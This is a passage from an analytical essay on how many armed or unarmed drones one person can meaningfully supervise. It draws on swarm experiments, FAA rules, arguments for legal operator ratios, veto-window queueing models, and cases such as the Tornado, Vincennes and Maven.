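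The commanders also had help from team members who laid out the robots, changed batteries, ran the software that relayed commands, and watched for accidents. Someone else sometimes chose the swarm's next task. "One person" refers only to the person giving the robots commands, and the whole crew was considerably larger.

The "100" also needs qualifying, because it includes simulated vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the team had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles, most of them small drones and the rest ground robots, plus between 30 and 125 simulated ones. On 16 November, the commander started with 91 physical vehicles, and 74 of them deployed in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in total. They were not all working at once, because many soon went out of action under the rules of the exercise. The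 next day, more than a hundred vehicles had tasks at the same time, all of them simulated.

The final shift involved even more vehicles, 140 physical and 50 simulated, but two commanders shared them.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander chose from a menu of "plays", ready-made tasks such as surveying the outside of a building or exploring its interior, instead of steering the robots. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares this to a quarterback in American football who calls a play and adjusts it to the weather and the defence. The commander could name the robots for a play or let the software choose them. A mission plan, written in advance, bundled many plays so that the commander could launch them at the press of a button. The robots then found their own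 routes, and, without human involvement, one drone could relieve another that was low on battery.

To estimate workload, the team recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Software turned these signals into scores for mental, physical and other kinds of demand, and combined them every five seconds into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

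The score crossed that threshold in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent, and at least once in eight of the twelve recorded shifts. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. Overload was more frequent in some periods. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload.

Two measurement problems make these figures less reliable. The eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so the team used an average value for visual demand from an older model instead of measuring it. The score therefore couldn't rise when the commander had more to look at, even though one of the two commanders named vision as the largest part of the workload. Stress also seems to have raised the physical score by speeding up the commanders' heart rate and breathing, so some of the measured overload may not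 have been real.

The number of robots does not seem to have been the main cause of overload. On 17 November, the longest overload came while the commander was trying to send orders through a failing system that had been restarted with only thirty simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than a hundred simulated vehicles operating, and the score mostly stayed in the normal range.

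The commander's workload tended to rise during preparation of a play and fall once the robots had received it. It also rose when drones blocked one another above the launch area, or when the commander was working out which robots were still usable. Simulated vehicles never block one another, so a largely simulated swarm is easier to supervise than a real one.

Adams and colleagues count the exercise as a success because the commanders completed their missions. A typical mission was to gather information about the town, find a high-value target and secure it. For the visitors, the aim was to launch every working vehicle at once and keep them busy for half an hour.

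None of the OFFSET missions required a commander to decide whether an attack was lawful under the principles of distinction and proportionality. The civilians, enemies and bombs in the town were printed markers, similar to barcodes, which DARPA had chosen because the robots could read them easily. A robot's camera read a marker, its software looked up in a table what the marker stood for, and the robot "attacked" by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with it. In a real town, someone has to work out whether a man on a roof is a sniper or is repairing a satellite dish.

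The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can send a large swarm around a town and usually not feel overwhelmed, but very weak evidence that the same person could control a large swarm of weapons as the law requires. In the interview, Adams calls the result a first step and not "a final solution", and the uses she has in mind are mostly deliveries and firefighting.

### Commanding a group as one unit

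One person could direct a hundred robots at Fort Campbell, but only about ten in many earlier experiments, mainly because the Fort Campbell operator was mostly commanding groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another swarm system, explains that the effort of commanding robots grows in proportion to their number when they work independently, but that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot.

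When an operator gives each order to a group of drones, fan-out counts groups instead of individual drones. If an order takes ten seconds (the interaction time) and the group then works for 90 seconds (the neglect time), fan-out is still ten. The operator can therefore handle a hundred drones in groups of ten, or a thousand in groups of a hundred.

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a version of this, also from the OFFSET programme. The user draws a map on a touchscreen to show how the swarm should spread out, and every rover receives it. Drawing the map should take about as long for a hundred rovers as for ten.

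The effort of giving orders can be nearly independent of the size of the swarm, but the effort of dealing with individual machines grows with it. If each drone needs just five seconds of individual attention every ten minutes, because it is stuck or has reported something strange, then 120 drones take up all of the operator's time, even if the operator gives orders to large groups.

*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that one team designed its robots to explore underground spaces with very little help from their single human supervisor. At the first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong object or location. The team added ways for the supervisor to step in, including a joystick, and the workload rose substantially as the fleet became larger and more complex. The robots could have kept operating without this supervision, but some of their mistakes would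 have gone uncorrected.

Group command also works only when it does not matter which robot does what. During one OFFSET shift, the software could assign either physical or simulated drones when launching a physical one could have endangered the safety crew. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand and later described feeling "red lined" in such situations. The swarm was no harder to fly than before, but someone could now get hurt if the commander chose the wrong drone. An armed swarm creates a similar risk every time a drone chooses a target.

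The operator also sees less of each machine. On the OFFSET display, robots carrying out the same play appeared as a single coloured group. The commander could point at one robot to see its battery level, equipment and task, but could not do this for a hundred robots at once. The town contained too many objects for the display to show, and the commander could hide whole categories. When a robot recognised an enemy marker, an icon appeared on the map with a ring showing the threat's range.

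A commander who sees an icon like this is in much the same position as the operator who sees only a symbol and the label "air-defence radar". This did no harm in the exercise because the markers were easy to read, unlike many real targets.

In the interview, Adams defends leaving out some details by saying that people who withdraw money from a cash machine don't need to know how it gets there from the bank. That is a good reason to hide the details of a battery swap, but a poor one for hiding the evidence that a vehicle is a military target, because an operator who has to approve an attack needs to judge that evidence. The more machines the operator supervises, the more tempting it is to treat this evidence as unnecessary detail.

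### Why there is no single number

The studies give very different answers, partly because their numbers don't mean the same thing.

| Source | Task | What the number is | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Wood | Searching simulated mazes | Average robots in motion | 0.89 to 9.09 |
| *Plan or not* | Search and rescue | Fan-out | 1.66 to 2.30 |
| Lee and colleagues | Search and rescue with 4, 8 or 12 robots | Best-performing team size | 8 |
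| *FleetScape* | Inspection by drones | Fleet size implied by timings | About 9 to 12 |
| Adams and colleagues | Searching a mock town by means of plays | Different vehicles deployed in one shift | 103 |

Capacity depends on the task, the interface and the autonomy of the machines. Olsen and Wood could raise or lower fan-out severalfold by changing the software or the maze, with the same people. Capacity may also depend on how much the size of a swarm varies, which is the subject of *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). Averaging these numbers would therefore be a mistake, as would treating the largest as the latest estimate of a fixed human limit.

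Testers can still measure how many machines one person can supervise with a particular system if they fix the mission, display and software version and decide beforehand what counts as adequate performance. The figure would hold only for those conditions, so a software update or a more crowded area could invalidate it. These limits do not settle whether a legal cap on machines per person makes sense.

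The number of machines one person can supervise depends most on the performance standard chosen. An army could truthfully report that its operator can direct a hundred drones, because she can send them all out and bring most of them back, even if she has time to look at the targets of only thirty.

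## The ratio as a rule

A legislature or a treaty could set the ratio itself, for instance at ten drones per operator, instead of letting the army choose the standard. Inspectors can count drones and people much more easily than they can measure attention. But someone has to justify the number and define which drones and people count. American civil aviation has had such a rule for years and is now partly moving away from it.

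### One pilot, one drone

Nobody in the United States may fly more than one small civil drone at a time without special permission. CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces the rule, which applies to the person at the controls, the pilot in command and the visual observer, who helps keep the aircraft in sight. A company therefore can't fly two drones at once with two pilots and one shared observer. The website of Rupprecht Law, a law firm, quotes guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that automation does not allow one person to operate several drones at once.

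The FAA can waive the limit. The government's online code of regulations (eCFR) includes it in the *List of regulations subject to waiver*, and the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* page lists flying several small drones with one pilot among the operations that need a waiver.

A limit of one aircraft per pilot is easy to defend when the pilot has to keep the aircraft in sight, since nobody can watch two parts of the sky at once. It is harder to defend for delivery drones that fly far out of sight on routes computed by software. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for such flights, known as Part 108, which contain no fixed ratio. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, a company must not give a "flight coordinator" more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal conditions and emergencies. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS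 Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate plans to fly multiple drones case by case.

The proposal's numerical caps apply to the size of a fleet. Nilsson lists limits from one aircraft to a hundred, depending on the type of permit. A company with a hundred aircraft could therefore meet its limit with one coordinator or with fifty.

Someone still has to work out how many aircraft a coordinator can manage. In its final report on a research project for the FAA, Anzen Unmanned treated this question as part of a task analysis, a step-by-step study of what the crew has to do, and then planned simulations and flight tests.

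Part 108 was not yet in force on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version had been under federal review since 10 July and was due on 7 December. The final rule will probably resemble the proposal. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff says that what the public has seen is "very much what's coming". Flights under the older small-drone rules would stay outside Part 108, so the limit of one drone per person would still apply to them.

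The civil example only partly supports a cap on armed drones. It shows that a ratio can work as a legal rule, but it also shows a regulator giving up the fixed number for a standard like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" once machines need less steering. That standard has some force in civil aviation because the FAA is independent of the companies and can refuse permission, whereas armies mostly approve their own operators. The purpose also differs, since a coordinator who keeps a hundred delivery drones from hitting anything never has to decide whether an attack is lawful.

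### Which machines and which people

Suppose a treaty allows fifty drones per operator. An army launches sixty drones under one operator, and ten crash. Of the fifty still flying, twenty carry explosives and thirty carry only cameras. The operator is over the limit if inspectors count drones launched, at the limit if they count drones airborne, and far below it if they count armed drones.

Launch records are easy to check, but they include destroyed drones, so the total keeps growing if the army replaces its losses. The number of drones in the air better reflects the operator's current workload. However, under that count an army can come into compliance because the enemy shot down half its swarm. The count also omits an armed drone that has landed on a roof to save its battery while it waits for a target.

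Counting armed machines comes closest to what the law is about, but a drone with six missiles would count as one machine and six drones that crash into their targets as six, even though either could carry out six attacks. An army might also argue that an operator who directs one lead drone supervises only one machine, even if forty others follow it. Oktenli, at the Lieber Institute, points out that an enemy who misleads the leader misleads every follower, so the followers have to count.

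The number of people is just as easy to inflate. A control room might hold a commander, a legal adviser, two intelligence analysts, a technician, a relief operator on break, and two operators who can abort attacks. If they are running a hundred drones, there are about twelve drones for each person on shift but fifty for each person who can stop an attack. The second figure is the relevant one for human control. To be able to stop an attack, a person needs a working radio link and the authority to use it without asking someone outside the room.

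The ratio can also mislead when operators share a swarm or when one operator serves several. Two operators with a hundred drones have fifty each on average, which describes their work well enough if each has a separate group. If both watch the whole swarm, each has a hundred drones to follow and may assume that the other has noticed a delivery van. An operator who serves two swarms of thirty is supervising sixty drones, but each swarm's records show her supervising only thirty.

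A counting rule could avoid most of these problems. At every moment, each machine able to attack must have one named person who can stop it, and nobody may be responsible for stopping more than a set number of machines. Assistants and spare operators are allowed but don't improve the ratio. If the link to a machine fails, it no longer has such a person and must stop attacking until it does.

This would also help with a problem Oktenli describes. Early in the war, some small Ukrainian teams worked much like a group in which every drone needs its own confirmation, and it is fairly easy to find out afterwards who decided what. In a larger swarm that succeeds as long as enough drones get through, no single drone's behaviour shows whether the operation was lawful, and responsibility spreads across the group. Oktenli wants legal reviewers to be able to say, before a swarm flies, where a human makes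 a judgement in each mode of operation. Naming a person responsible for each armed machine would be a start, though that person might still be approving labels on a map.

### The argument from attention

The usual reason for wanting a cap is that nobody can pay proper attention to hundreds of possible attacks. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaningful human control requires a person who can judge attacks during the mission.
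2. A person can judge only a limited number of attacks in a given time.
3. With enough machines per person, the number of attacks to judge exceeds that limit.
4. Inspectors can count machines and people.
5. Therefore, the law should cap the number of machines per person.

Governments that think humans exercise control during planning will reject the argument's opening premise. They have a point about a two-minute attack in an empty desert, where it hardly matters whether the operator has one drone or a hundred, but not about an hour-long search near a town. The argument therefore applies only to some missions, which is already a problem for a universal cap.

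A person's capacity to judge attacks is limited. The commanders at Fort Campbell directed a hundred robots, but they had no attacks to judge. Better software could raise the limit, for example by placing a drone's picture beside last week's reconnaissance photograph or by discarding doubtful targets before the operator sees them, but some limit would remain. An operator who needs 20 seconds to examine each possible target can examine at most 180 an hour, even without pauses.

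The step from more machines to too many judgements is where the argument is weakest. An operator's load depends on three things:

share of time busy = machines × possible targets per machine per hour × seconds per judgement ÷ 3,600

If each judgement takes 20 seconds and the operator is busy for no more than 70 per cent of her time, the number of drones she can handle depends on how often each one finds something for her to judge. The 70 per cent threshold comes from the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

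| Each drone finds a possible target | Drones per operator |
|---|---|
| Once a minute | 2 |
| Once every ten minutes | 21 |
| Once an hour | 126 |

The rows differ only in place, with the same operator, drones and screen in each. A cap of twenty would be about right for the middle row, ten times too high for the top one and six times too low for the bottom one. These figures are also averages, and targets tend to appear in groups. If ten drones reach a convoy at the same moment, ten pictures arrive together and the operator doesn't get to the last one for three minutes.

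Defenders of the cap can reasonably reply that, other things being equal, more armed drones can carry out more attacks. If each drone destroys itself when it attacks, the number of drones is also the maximum number of attacks. Laws often use crude proxies, such as limits on lorry drivers' hours. At extreme ratios, the exact assumptions matter little. If one person supervises a thousand armed drones and each finds one possible target an hour, she would need more than five hours to look at the targets from each hour of flight, so she can't judge each attack individually, however good her display is.

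This defence supports a high ceiling, which rules out clearly implausible claims of individual judgement. It supports a low ceiling, such as ten, only if there is evidence about the particular mission.

Inspectors can count machines and people once the counting rules are fixed, but a head count doesn't show whether each person has the necessary training and information. An army could easily comply by giving abort buttons to fifty inattentive conscripts. That would reduce the number of machines per person, but the quality of judgement might well fall too.

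The argument shows that control by individual judgement becomes implausible above some number of machines, and that this number varies enormously with the mission. It does not show that control exists below that number, and few supporters of a cap would say that it does. But if the ratio is the only number in a treaty, governments will have every reason to present compliance with it as proof of control.

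### The argument from concentrated power

The number of machines one person directs would matter even if operators had unlimited attention. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats today are held back by their need for people to carry out their orders, since people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

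Amodei has in mind an army of millions or billions of drones, controlled by very powerful AI, that could defeat any military and follow every citizen around. Nothing like it exists, and he says that most of the weapons now used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. He worries about democracies as well as dictatorships. Democracies have safeguards against using the military on their own population, such as the Posse Comitatus Act in the United States, but he thinks a government might get around them if it needed very few people to do so.

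The argument can be reduced to a few steps:

1. Rulers who wanted to use force on a large scale have needed many people to cooperate.
2. Some of those people might refuse a cruel or unlawful order, and this restrains rulers.
3. The more machines one operator can direct, the fewer people have to cooperate.
4. A cap on machines per operator preserves a larger number of people who can refuse.

A cap on the number of drones per operator would make it more likely that at least one operator refuses an order, but it wouldn't change the average share of drones held back. An army with 10,000 armed drones needs 200 operators if each may direct 50, and 10 if each may direct 1,000. If each operator independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, an average of 5 per cent of the drones stay on the ground in either case. But the chance that nobody refuses is about 60 per cent with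 10 operators and about 1 in 30,000 with 200.

Real refusals aren't independent, because people who see others refuse or comply are more likely to do the same. Being able to choose the operators may matter more than any of these probabilities, since ten fanatics are much easier to find than two hundred and a plan is easier to keep secret among ten.

The argument for a cap depends only on the claim that soldiers sometimes refuse orders and that rulers have to allow for this. A cap would not guarantee that they refuse, since large numbers of soldiers have taken part in many past atrocities.

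A more serious objection is that a ruler who is prepared to massacre civilians will not be stopped by a rule about staffing. The rule would be worthless on the day of the massacre. Any benefit would come from the years before, when an army working under a cap of ten may have built its control stations and trained its crews around that number. Changing them would then take time and the help of engineers, who could also refuse. If the cap is only a software setting, this benefit largely disappears. The cap also has to prevent colleagues from taking over the drones of an operator who refuses, which it does only if they are already at their own limit.

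A strict cap would also hurt a small country more than a larger enemy, because the small country wants drones partly to make up for a shortage of soldiers. Amodei points out that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and would probably be key to Taiwan's. Such a country might prefer a different safeguard. Amodei suggests more direct oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. For instance, a parliament could require its consent before armed drones fly over the country's cities, which would not take soldiers away from the front.

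Still, a ratio suits concerns about concentrated power much better than concerns about attention. The number of operators is a poor proxy for how attentive they are, but the number of people who must cooperate to use a swarm almost directly measures how concentrated power over it is. That number is the total number of drones divided by the number each operator may direct. Calculating it doesn't require measuring the operators' alertness, and the result doesn't depend on how often the drones find targets.

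The two concerns require counting different people. A mechanic who arms the drones can't judge an attack, so he doesn't add to the human attention an attack gets. But if his refusal would keep the drones on the ground, he is one more obstacle to a would-be dictator. He is a weaker obstacle than the operator, because he may not know what the drones will be used for when he arms them.

### Four hard cases

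Spider's Web is the easiest case for a cap on drones per pilot. Ukraine smuggled roughly a hundred small drones close to Russian airbases in wooden containers and launched them in a simultaneous attack across several time zones. If reports of one pilot per drone are right, the operation would have satisfied even a cap of one, but it also needed about a hundred willing pilots, besides the people who moved the containers.

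But we can learn little from the ratio about how well the pilots could judge their attacks. If Just Security is right that the drones could carry on after losing the signal, nobody could stop a drone once that happened, even though it still had a pilot. The choice of target probably helped the pilots make lawful judgements more than their number did, because an airbase is hard to mistake for something civilian.

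At the other extreme, the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology ran a drone test that state television showed on 20 January 2026. The military says one soldier can control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). The trade site DroneXL (2026) adds that the drones were fixed-wing aircraft launched simultaneously from several vehicles.

This is weak evidence. The reports all rely on a state broadcaster, and they differ on an important point: DroneXL says that one soldier did direct the drones, whereas the Asia Society (2026) reports only the statement that one soldier *could*. The figure of 200 also doesn't show what the soldier decided. If he picked an area and the software did everything else, the figure measures the automation. If he had to examine one possible target per drone, at 20 seconds each, he would have needed more than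 an hour.

A second Chinese claim shows how misleading the number of people can be. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the China Electronics Technology Group says one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. The group's engineers add that the drones can complete the mission with no signal and without human control. The ratio is 1:96 if it counts people on shift. But nobody can stop an attack when the signal is gone, so the swarm would then exceed any cap based on the number of people who can.

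The Chinese claims look more worrying if the concern is concentrated power. At 200 drones per soldier, an army of 10,000 drones would need 50 operators. The launch vehicles presumably had crews, who could also refuse orders.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates 200 simulated aircraft under human supervision. A hypothetical swarm of that size might have one operator, 198 unarmed scouts and two armed drones that can each attack once. Its ratio is 1:200 if every aircraft counts and 1:2 if only armed ones do. The operator has at most two attacks to judge, and the scouts may help her by photographing the same lorry from different sides. A cap on all aircraft would force the army to send fewer scouts, so she would know less about what she was attacking.

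Counting only armed drones is sensible here but easy to exploit. Suppose the scouts also send coordinates to an artillery battery twenty kilometres away. The swarm still has only two armed drones, but the operator may now be helping to direct dozens of attacks. To cover the artillery's attacks, the count would have to include every weapon that uses the swarm's information to fire.

The last case satisfies the strictest possible ratio, one operator to one drone. Whenever the drone finds a possible target, the operator has two seconds to approve or reject it. If this happens every ten minutes, she is busy for about 0.3 per cent of the time, so her workload is also very low. She still has almost no chance of noticing that the supposed radar vehicle is a van. Another operator might have ten drones, each finding a possible target every half hour, and take a minute over each decision. She would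 be busy for a third of the time but would almost certainly exercise better judgement.

An operator with two seconds to approve a strike can still be some check on concentrated power. She doesn't have time to assess the target, but she has had days to decide whether she is willing to do the job.

### Has a government proposed a military cap?

The idea of turning Amodei's concern into a legal ratio comes from Haye Kesteloo, a journalist at DroneXL. In a March 2026 article about Amodei's warning, he predicted that within six months at least one Western government would propose a maximum number of drones per operator as a basis for regulating autonomous weapons. He expected the proposal to be non-binding and to have no effect on China or on armed groups.

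Kesteloo named no government and cited no draft, so his article is a forecast, not evidence that any government was working on such a cap. Whether any government has proposed one since is unconfirmed. The American directive sets no ratio, and the ICRC's call for limits on scale gives no figure.

A government that did want a cap would have to decide which of the two concerns it should address. If the concern is attention, the cap should count the armed machines whose attacks one person may have to judge, and the government should set the number by testing each system on each kind of mission, much as the FAA proposes to do case by case for civil flights. The cap would also need a minimum time per decision, because otherwise an operator with one drone and two seconds to decide would meet it. If the concern is concentrated power, a single number for the whole army makes more sense, because the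 terrain and the number of targets don't affect how many people are able to refuse.

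## Time to decide and time to stop an attack

"Time to decide" can mean several things, and a minimum time per decision achieves very little if it applies to the wrong one.

### Review time, presentation rate and veto window

Review time is how long a person spends on one possible target, from opening the evidence to reaching a decision. The presentation rate is the number of possible targets the system shows its reviewers each minute. It depends on the drones, their sensors and what is on the ground. The veto window is the time between the announcement of an attack and the attack itself, which engineers or commanders choose in advance.

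Review time and presentation rate determine how busy the reviewers are:

operator load = presentation rate × review time ÷ number of reviewers

If three targets arrive each minute and each review takes half a minute, the load on a single reviewer is 1.5. She finishes two reviews a minute, so the backlog grows by one target a minute and reaches about forty after forty minutes. Whenever the load is above 1, the backlog keeps growing for as long as targets keep arriving.

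A backlog of decisions lets some targets get away if the drones must wait for approval. If the operator has only a veto, the army loses control, because drones can attack before the operator has reviewed their targets.

### One reviewer and a sixty-second window

A load below 1 does not guarantee control. Suppose one operator holds a veto over the drones in the valley, her reviews take 30 seconds on average, and the window is 60 seconds. She seems to have twice the time she needs.

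The simplest model of a queue makes three assumptions about her work. Targets appear at random moments, independently of one another. The length of her reviews follows an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few very long ones. She takes targets in order and finishes every review, even if the window closes while she is still looking. In the long run, the share of windows that expire before she finishes is then

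e^(−(reviews she can finish per minute − targets per minute) × window in minutes)

She can finish two reviews a minute and the window is one minute, so at one target a minute the share is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. The last column below assumes that every review takes exactly 30 seconds, instead of an exponentially distributed time.

| Targets a minute | Operator load | Windows that expire, reviews vary | Windows that expire, every review 30 seconds |
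|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 18% |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 82% | 75% |

In the top row, almost all the failures come from long reviews. About 14 per cent of her reviews take more than a minute even when nothing else is waiting, and these may well be the difficult cases that most need her attention. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, these failures would nearly disappear. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between the two columns. In the bottom row, the assumption about review times matters much less because most of the delay comes from waiting in the queue. On average, decisions there come five minutes after the announcement, which is four minutes too late.

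Keeping the operator below the 70 per cent threshold that Cummings and Mitchell cite would not solve this. At exactly 70 per cent, 55 per cent of the windows expire when reviews vary.

The model is crude. A queue at a load of 0.9 takes hours to reach its long-run average, so a forty-minute mission that starts with no backlog would have better results than the bottom row shows. A sensible operator would also skip targets whose windows had closed, so she could reach more of the others in time. But the drones would attack the skipped targets without a completed review. Real targets also tend to come in groups, and if ten arrive together, she can finish only two reviews before the windows close.

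The model also leaves out the time needed to switch between tasks. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on how people and swarms work together, cites evidence that people may need up to seven seconds to return to a task after an interruption. If each review takes the operator seven seconds longer, her load at 1.8 targets a minute rises from 0.9 to 1.11, and the backlog never stops growing. A small error in the measured review time can therefore make the difference between a long queue and one she can never clear.

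An army could cut the share of expired windows to 5 per cent by lengthening the window to about three minutes at one target a minute, or about fifteen minutes at 1.8 targets a minute. It could also add a second reviewer who shares the same queue, which would cut the figure in the bottom row from 82 to 20 per cent.

The number of drones affects the formula's result only through the presentation rate. For example, two swarms might each have fifty drones and one operator. In the first, each drone finds a possible target about once every eight hours, which gives 0.1 targets a minute. In the second, each drone finds one about every 28 minutes, which gives 1.8. Both swarms have an operator-to-drone ratio of 1:50, but 15 per cent of the windows expire in the first and 82 per cent in the second. An inspector can tell the swarms apart from a log of announcements and decisions, but not from the ratio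 alone.

### Fatal decisions and the time available for them

For decades, air defence crews have had little time to decide whether to fire. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the Patriot crew. They sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, most likely because of a power fault in the Tornado's equipment.

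The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace that the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

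Delay would probably have saved the Tornado because the extra seconds would have brought new evidence. Without new evidence, even another minute spent looking at the same symbol might have achieved nothing. The crew could not know whether new evidence would arrive, and if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed them. They had also complied with their rules of engagement, so a check on compliance alone would have found nothing wrong with their decision.

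*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes what followed. Three days later, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. The Tornado and F-18 shootdowns were 2 of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign. Bode and Watts say that the Americans ran the Patriot in automatic mode, which reduces the operator's role to a veto, and that operators typically have only a few seconds to use it. The inquiry's figure of one minute in the Tornado case is much longer, but the extra time did not lead to a better decision.

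On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51, after what the Pentagon's investigators called an "extremely short decision window". Four minutes were not enough for the crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, to identify the airliner correctly. They took it for an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

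The ship's computer in fact showed the aircraft climbing. It had also automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know the number had changed, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude did not. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data and decided not to fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified the airliner's civilian code at almost the same moment the Vincennes fired.

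That last detail suggests that a little more time might have helped, but stress, the layout of the display and what the crew of the Vincennes already expected to see seem to have mattered at least as much. The captain of the Sides had no more time and still reached the right conclusion.

In January 2020, on a night when Iran expected American missiles, an Iranian crew had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire. They shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts relay, the operator fired after jamming or heavy network traffic kept his request for permission from reaching his superiors.

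The best-known report of short reviews concerns human targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that marked residents of Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

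The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's additional restrictions.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent examination that an officer then carries out in 20 seconds. Even a complete record of review times couldn't show whether the officers considered anything besides the person's sex, although they would have had little time to do so in 20 seconds.

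### The pace of AI-assisted targeting

Lavender and similar systems recommend targets to people at headquarters. Although they are not swarms, they are the best available evidence of how the rate of targets presented to people changes when software does the searching.

The largest recent example is Maven, a Pentagon system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and proposes targets. The United States used it in its war with Iran in 2026. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cites a Pentagon figure of more than 2,000 targets struck in the first four days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. That is a strike every three to five minutes around the clock. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War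 on Iran* reports the Trump administration's count of 11,000 targets by day 32, or about 340 a day, which roughly agrees with that estimate.

Maven can propose targets much faster than that. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, a new target appears about every 17 seconds. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would require at least two people on duty at all times, and reviewing each for five minutes would require at least 18. A daily total is therefore little help in judging human control unless the army also reveals how many people review the targets.

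In March 2026, the chief technology officer of Palantir, the company that runs Maven, said that one person had done the planning for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, and that planning for half as many had once taken 50 to 100 people six months. If that person worked twelve hours every day, planning averaged about five minutes per target. This estimate relies on a seller's claim and doesn't cover the final decision to strike. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

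The evidence on how this pace affects judgement is mostly anecdotal. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person who supervises several systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and step in fast enough, and said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

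One strike in the Iran war hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. At the end of March, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part. A former senior defence official, whom Singh quotes from the Financial Times, said that the school may have been on target lists for years and that somebody should have flagged it before the strike. If he is right, the fault lay in old information that a review should have caught, whether or not AI was used.

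In principle, if software finds a target in a minute instead of a day, commanders could let reviewers use the saved time to check it. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that allied governments should use the same technology to improve oversight. So far armies seem to prefer the speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a further step towards faster targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. That finding concerns harm rather than review time, but it gives no support to the hope that saved time goes into more careful checks.

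### Getting a swarm to stop

An operator who spots a van in time still has to stop the drone before it releases a bomb, because no order will help after that. The abort delay is the time from her order until the drone is no longer going to attack. It includes sending the signal, passing it from drone to drone if the swarm works that way, and the drone's reaction. Hussein and colleagues report that longer delays on the link generally worsen interaction between people and robots. The delay also shortens the time available for a veto. If an order takes 10 seconds to work, a 60-second window gives the operator only 50 seconds. In the queue above, with one target a minute, this raises the share of reviews that come too late from 37 to 43 per cent.

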